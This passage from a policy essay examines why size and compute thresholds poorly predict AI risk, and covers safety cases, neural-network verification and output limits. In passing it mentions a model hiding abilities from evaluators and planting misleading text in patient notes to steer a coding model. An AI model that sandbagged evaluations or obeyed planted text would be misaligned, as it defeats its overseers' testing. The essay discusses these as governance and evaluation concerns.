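A tenfold fall in the required size takes about 3.3 halvings (log2(10)). At the Densing Law's rate of one halving every 3.5 months, the gap closes in about 12 months. Benchmarks may exaggerate that rate, but even at one halving every 12 months, the gap closes in about 40 months. Lowering the exemption to 1 billion parameters would double these periods and leave far more models subject to the law.

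Making the law also takes time. Aguirre notes that the AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. With a 12-month halving time, the required size would fall elevenfold in that period, closing the whole gap in the example before the rule applied to anyone. With a 3.5-month halving time, it would fall by a factor of about 4,000. That is too far to extrapolate a benchmark trend, but a legislature can't assume that its threshold will still be right when the law takes effect.

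A size threshold would remain effective much longer against a danger that depends on broad recall of facts than against one that depends on reasoning or on writing persuasive text. At the rate Bojie Li measured for recall of obscure facts, 0.13 points a month, models of a given size would take about ten years to close the 16-point gap with today's models ten times as large. At the upper end of Li's range, 0.33 points a month, they would take four years. The lower end is negative, so at that rate the gap would never close. Search tools shorten the time that a threshold remains effective for dangers that depend on recall.

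Compute thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 25 months. Aguirre cites a slower historical rate from image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, at which the same drop would take about 30 months.

All these calculations depend on where the danger starts, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The starting figure of 100 billion is therefore a guess, and a legislature would have to make a similar one.

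### Hooker's objection and the case of o1-mini

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper on compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She concluded that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, quotes this conclusion and lists three ways a model can become more capable without crossing a training threshold. Its developer can distill a larger model, fine-tune an existing one with less than 1% of the original compute, or let the model use more computation when it answers.

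An early example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI released both in September 2024, around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53 that also set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, and almost certainly would not have met the bill's threshold.

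Its release also weakened a prediction Heim and Koessler had made earlier that year, that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. The prediction may still hold for broad ability, but it held up less well in coding and mathematics, which lend themselves to reinforcement learning.

Adding test-time compute to the threshold is an obvious fix, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that a combined threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The same file would be exempt on a laptop and covered in a data center. The essay also suggests that the danger from extra compute is limited, because a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Gains level off until researchers find ways past the plateau.

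### Why lowering the threshold catches ordinary work

If small models are dangerous, a regulator might simply lower the line. Puri tested that idea by comparing his simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns with five kinds of legitimate computing:

- recognizing objects for self-driving cars
- predicting protein structures
- transcribing calls to customer service centers
- detecting spam
- training recommendation engines

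Each of these needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for one typical academic biology experiment could have generated hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic text, images or speech. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the ordinary work. Puri argues that such a limit, imposed through measures such as export controls on chips, would hurt hardware makers, strain relations between countries and hinder research collaborations.

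His comparison concerns the computation used to run and train systems, but a parameter limit has a similar problem. A limit low enough to cover the 7-billion-parameter models from the persuasion experiments would also cover models that people run at home to summarize documents or write code. It could not separate harmful systems from harmless ones, because both would be the same files.

### Splitting, packing and quantizing

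A parameter limit is also easy to meet without making the system smaller. Instead of a 40-billion-parameter model, a developer could build five specialist models with 8 billion parameters each and a small program that sends each question to the right one. Each model would fall below a 10-billion limit. A developer could also store two 8-bit parameters inside one 16-bit number and have the software separate them again, which halves the count without changing any answer.

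Quantizing a model would get it under a limit set in gigabytes but not one set in parameters. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness, because an operation on low-precision numbers requires less work from the hardware than one on high-precision numbers. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations both in the format the developer used and as their 16-bit equivalent, then taking the higher figure.

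Careful drafting can close most of these loopholes. A rule could count the total size, in bits, of the parameters in every model a system contains. But it would then have to define where a system ends, which is unclear when a small model calls a larger one over the internet. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just under any legal threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that cost both sides money without making anyone safer.

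### A threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it is correlated with a model's prediction error, which is correlated with its abilities, which are correlated with risk, and each of these correlations is imperfect. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They think it should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models, not the threshold, should determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

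They compare this with environmental regulation, where the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level and studies the site in detail only if it has. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the rule requires only registration, because at worst some companies fill in unnecessary forms. On this view, compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can test models well themselves. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says compute thresholds are popular because they make it easy to identify systems of concern in advance, though imperfectly.

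The reply works well for models that a threshold catches by mistake, since Article 52 of the AI Act lets a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP argue that it poses no systemic risk. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. A filter saves effort only because regulators don't look closely at the models below it, and Heim and Koessler justify this by saying that most of those models are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. This is a weaker, probabilistic version of the argument that small models are safe. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave part of that problem to other laws.

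European law has a partial remedy. The Commission can use Annex XIII to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but only if someone notices the model first. The executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biology, and as of July 2024 only one model was thought to have passed it. Heim and Koessler doubt that such a threshold would work for specialist biological tools. Those tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so many laboratories could pass any threshold low enough to matter, and the tools' capabilities depend more on data quality than on compute.

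Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, such as companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. That would have covered o1-mini, since OpenAI made it. It would not cover a small group that distills a capable open model for a few hundred dollars. The proposal also does not address narrow systems.

### Revising the number

Any threshold can be updated. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds as algorithms improve, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year. Before these laws passed, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium on training above one threshold and regulation above a lower one, with an international body adjusting both as new techniques appeared.

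As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs become dangerous, which gives regulators a reason to lower a compute threshold. They also have a reason to raise it, because cheaper chips and larger budgets push more models over the line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator with a small staff will feel that workload daily but may not notice a dangerous model below the threshold until someone misuses it. The pressure is therefore likely to favor raising the threshold, even though exempting small models safely would require lowering it.

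### Restricting research to keep a threshold valid

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, propose slowing the expiry of such thresholds. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition against the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors and could use only approved techniques.

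To enforce this, the treaty would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days a change would need both countries' approval.

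Updating the thresholds would not be enough. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

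They therefore want to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. The ban would cover better methods for training general models, techniques for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

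This is the most consistent answer to the expiry problem, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. The draft calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accepts that no government is ready to sign. The agreement also can't undo what people already know, since the methods for distilling and quantizing models are public. The draft accepts that people will keep using powerful models whose parameters are already available.

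Its definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which appears to exclude the computation a teacher model uses to write examples. Distilling R1 into an 8-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^20 operations on the student's side, one-fiftieth of the amount that would require permission. Training that student's base model from scratch would exceed the ban's threshold, although it also has only 8 billion parameters.

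### Caps on training and on running

Aguirre would cap the computation that goes into any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed limit applies to a whole system of connected networks and other software, so splitting a large model into small ones would not avoid it. Chips could enforce both limits, because their built-in security features can stop them from working without a license that has to be renewed. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved. Aguirre concedes that a cap might still become irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability.

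The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence and are far too high to stop small models from causing harm. A disinformation campaign of the size Puri simulated needs about 5.4 tokens per second. Generating them with a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 × 10^10 operations per second, about a billionth of Aguirre's speed limit.

Aguirre's plan does give small systems a legal benefit. Developers of AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous would be liable for any harm it causes, even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this liability by giving a credible estimate showing that their system's compute is no more than a tenth of the caps. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could also qualify for the exemption. But in a note on licensing, Aguirre writes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself.

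## What a developer can claim about a system because it is small

A threshold has to cover every developer's models, but a developer vouching for one system knows its training data, tools and users, so its claims can be much more specific than a legal threshold. The usual form for such a claim is a safety case, a type of structured argument already used in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries.

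### How a safety case states a limit

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out in detail how a developer could argue that a model is unable to do serious harm by hacking. Their template links each claim to evidence, with an argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The top claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to test, so the developer keeps breaking it into narrower claims until each one can be tested.

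For familiar kinds of attack, the narrower claims concern risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, a person without security training uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The developer then picks proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well untrained people and apprentices do on the same exercises with only a search engine.

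A model's failure is evidence of limited capability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed. To account for sophisticated attackers, they must give the model a browser and agent software, fine-tune it, and revise the prompts until further effort brings little improvement. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, a government might get more out of the model by fine-tuning it on a private collection of software flaws. Developers can't test for unfamiliar kinds of attack in advance, so they must watch for them after release and have a procedure for taking the system offline.

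Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the least demanding risk models first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable for a general model but risky for a specialized one, which may fail easy tasks outside its field but succeed at a hard one within it.

Size plays only a small part in the template. A developer can track how performance changes with size across a model family. A smooth trend is some evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which a model would have to make in order to hide its abilities from evaluators who fine-tune it.

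*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that safety cases make. Some claims of limited capability depend on controls, such as having no network connection or a short list of approved tools. A filter that blocks bad answers is also a control, even if users think the model is refusing. Other claims are intrinsic, meaning they depend on the model itself. A claim based on size is intrinsic, and it is harder to check than one based on a control. An inspector can confirm that a computer has no network connection, but confirming a parameter count reveals little about what the model can do.

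### What a claim based on size has to fix

A claim based on small size has to describe the whole system. Clymer and colleagues use "macrosystem" for all the models a developer deploys, plus the other software and the people who run them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, likewise argue for judging a deployment by its rules for when to look something up, call a larger model or ask a person. They describe model size as "one control knob among several". A developer who cites a parameter count should therefore add up the parameters of every model in the system, including any that check or choose answers, and state their numerical precision.

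The parameters also have to stay fixed, so the developer should identify the exact file the claim covers, for instance by a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Developers of those applications can't promise that the parameters will stay fixed.

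The developer must also state in its claim who could retrain the model. If it keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it has to consider employees and thieves. If it publishes them, anyone could retrain the model, so the claim must hold even if someone devotes the model's whole capacity to a harmful task.

The developer also has to list every permitted tool and explain what prevents the system from using others. Tests of the model without tools are weak evidence of what it can do with them, especially if one of the tools is a larger model.

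A developer who claims that a small model has limited abilities should name the methods evaluators used to bring those abilities out. These should include training the model on a larger model's written solutions. Evaluators who fine-tune only on a few human demonstrations could miss an inexpensive improvement that an attacker would find.

Finally, the claim should have an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window and require a new assessment to extend it, as nuclear regulators do with licenses. If the model size needed for an ability halves every three or four months, a tenfold margin disappears in about a year, so the claim should expire before then. An expiry date does little once the parameters are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

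Clymer and colleagues also recommend that an independent team write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides before deciding. This would be useful for small models, because people trying to prove the developer wrong are the most likely to find a new use for its model.

### Proving how a small network behaves

Small size can also make mathematical proof practical. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, not only the ones someone tests. The verifier searches for an input that would break a stated rule, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

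One of the best-known examples is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the correct advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, and they worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use. That network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options, which are carrying on, turning weakly or strongly left, and turning weakly or strongly right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

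Engineers had tested earlier versions of ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in an untested situation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove that this could not happen. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

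If we knew which units were on (passing their number on) and which were off (returning zero), the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, could then check whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. To avoid going through them all, Reluplex starts with a trial solution in which some units may have impossible values, and repairs these one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit five times. The researchers found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

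Reluplex checked ten rules. Under two of them, a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours in total. Another rule limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

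The search also found a real fault, an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining. A different rule failed in 35 of the 36 networks tested, and they later decided the behavior was acceptable and the rule too strict. Verification can prove only the rules that people think to write, and some of those will be wrong. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed, which they acknowledge leaves the proofs without a complete guarantee.

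### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that includes 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks. Some of these checks originally took days, and each tool now has 116 seconds per check.

The networks in the contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the upper figure is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. The largest network classifies images, and the verifiers only have to decide whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image could change its label. The networks are far smaller when a rule has to hold for everything they might encounter. For example, the verifiers must check one set of control networks over the whole range of states, and each of those networks has only 1,000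 to 4,000 parameters.

A network's inclusion in the contest also means only that the tools tried to verify it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had earlier run out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

Transformers are harder to verify. One set of tasks in the contest uses two transformers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, that were simplified so the verification tools could handle them. They sort small pictures into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. A language model with 4 billion parameters is more than 50,000 times larger. A few bigger networks in the contest also contain transformer layers, but they take only four or five input numbers, compared with 3,072 for the picture classifiers.

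The contest includes a language task. A larger language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example to recognize when a person is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network. It applies to a region of numbers around known paraphrases of a sentence, and a new paraphrase could fall outside that region.

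Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### Limiting the output

A developer can also restrict a system's possible outputs, which limits how much information each answer can carry, whatever the model's size. Consider a medical coding model, which reads a doctor's notes and assigns a diagnosis code for billing. If it must choose from a list of 70,000 codes, roughly the size of the American diagnosis list, each answer carries at most log2(70,000) ≈ 16.1 bits. The surrounding software can enforce this limit by rejecting anything that isn't on the list.

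The size argument has no common unit for a model's capacity and the harm it could do. With an output limit, bits can serve as that unit for one kind of harm, providing written instructions for a weapon. A page of 3,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits. At 16.1 bits per answer, the model would need at least 187 answers to convey that page, and it would have to use the codes as a cipher. An ordinary coding model has not learned to do that, but someone could train it to, which is another reason to freeze the parameters.

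A developer can easily loosen the bound by accident. Returning ten codes per patient raises it to about 161 bits. Adding a 32-bit confidence score to a single code triples the bound for that code, and adding a field for a written explanation makes the bound useless.

A limit on the information in a system's output does not limit the consequences of that output. An ACAS Xu network chooses among five options, so its advice carries at most 2.3 bits, but one wrong choice could cause a collision.

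### Three systems and the same questions

The table compares the ACAS Xu networks with two imagined versions of a medical coding model. Both use the same file of 4 billion parameters, but one returns only a code from the list, while the other writes free text, browses the web and runs code.

| Question | Collision avoidance | Medical coder, codes only | Medical coder with text and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
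| How large is it? | About 13,000 parameters in each of 45 networks | 4 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| What else is in the system? | Sensors, flight controls, operators | List of codes, filter, billing software | Browser, code interpreter, any site it can reach |
| Who can retrain it? | The manufacturer | The developer, if it keeps the file | The developer, if it keeps the file |
| Which tools can it use? | None | None | Browser and code interpreter |
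| How much can one answer carry? | 2.3 bits | 16.1 bits | About 17,000 bits in 1,000 tokens |
| How should evaluators look for failures? | Search every input in a range | Plant misleading text in patient notes; attack the filter | Fine-tune it on a larger model's work; build agents around it |
| When does the claim expire? | When the networks or the aircraft change | When the model, the list or the software changes | Within months, or sooner if the tools change |

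The figure of 17,000 bits assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token carries up to 16.6 bits, about as much as a medical code. Free text can contain thousands of tokens, though, and readers can understand it without a cipher.

The developer of the collision-avoidance system can claim and prove, allowing for rounding errors, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in a defined set of dangerous situations. The proof does not cover a faulty sensor or an aircraft that turns too slowly, so the developer needs a separate argument for those. The developer also has to repeat the proof after any retraining.

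Small size helps mainly by making that proof practical, but it isn't why the system is narrow. The original table was over 600 times larger than the networks and no more general, because it also took in a few numbers and returned a piece of advice. A system in that role couldn't write malware, whatever its size.

A developer's claims about the coding model that returns only codes depend mainly on the output restriction. The model's size rules out very little, since 4 billion parameters could hold about 8,000 textbooks at 2 bits per parameter. Verifiers can't handle a model that large, but programmers can check the filter, which is a short piece of ordinary software. The developer can then claim that no user of the official service will get a useful set of dangerous instructions from it, even if the model has learned some.

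That claim depends on keeping the file secure. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 2 GB, and anyone who copies it can run it without the filter. Publishing the model would therefore invalidate the claim, even though the model's size would not change.

The claim also leaves out the harm that wrong codes can do. If the model assigns too expensive a diagnosis on one bill in a hundred, a million bills will include 10,000 overcharges. Someone could also hide text in the notes to influence which code the model chooses. Abbas and colleagues would put a price on errors such as overcharges and count them among the system's costs. For errors that can't sensibly be priced, such as a serious clinical mistake, they would set a maximum probability that the system must not exceed, however much money it saves. A hospital that uses the codes for treatment decisions as well as billing would need the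 stricter rule.

Once the model has free text, a browser and code execution, neither its size nor its output supports a claim that it can't do serious harm. There are good reasons to include the browser. Abbas and colleagues point out that a medical assistant that works offline protects privacy but can be dangerous if its information is out of date. But a browser can also send information out, because a web address can carry hundreds of characters to whoever runs the site. Verification doesn't help either, since the model is too large to verify and nobody knows how to write "gives no useful help to a criminal" as a rule about numbers.

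The developer would then have to make an ordinary inability argument by testing the complete system on proxy tasks for each serious danger. It could also run the code on a machine with no network connection and limit the browser to a few medical sites that accept no submissions. These controls would bring the system closer to the version that returns only codes, but the developer would need separate evidence that each one works.

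### Size as evidence alongside tests

Defenders of the size argument can reply that developers rarely rely on size alone. A small model that has failed every test for dangerous capabilities seems safer than a large model with the same results, and it would be wasteful to ignore the difference.

A model's small size can be evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, and a calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much this adds to testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability, and tests would miss it one time in five. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.2%. If the model's small size had already lowered the starting estimate to 5%, the same result would bring it down to about 1.0%. In this example, size roughly halves the remaining risk, which is about the same reduction as using tests that miss the ability half as often.

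To get the chance down to 0.1%, a developer would need tests that miss the ability no more than about 0.9% of the time in the first model and about 1.9% in the smaller one. The smaller model's tests can therefore be slightly less sensitive, but they are still necessary. Small size might lower the estimated chance a great deal for broad knowledge of obscure facts, and hardly at all for writing persuasive messages.

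The calculation treats the size estimate and the tests as independent evidence, which is generous because our estimates of what small models can do come largely from testing them. If the usual tests fail to bring out an ability, both will be wrong for the same reason. A new training method could also make both out of date at once.

Size deserves the most weight when a developer can compare models from one family. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter coding model has a 70-billion-parameter sibling, and the developer gives both the same medical training, tools and fine-tuning. If the larger model also fails the dangerous tasks, the smaller one probably has a real margin of safety. A developer who starts from a published family of models can often run this comparison, though it costs more than testing the small model alone. The comparison should also include easier versions of each task, which Clymer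 and colleagues recommend for measuring how far a model is from a dangerous ability. If the larger model can do these, the margin is smaller than its failures on the full tasks suggest.
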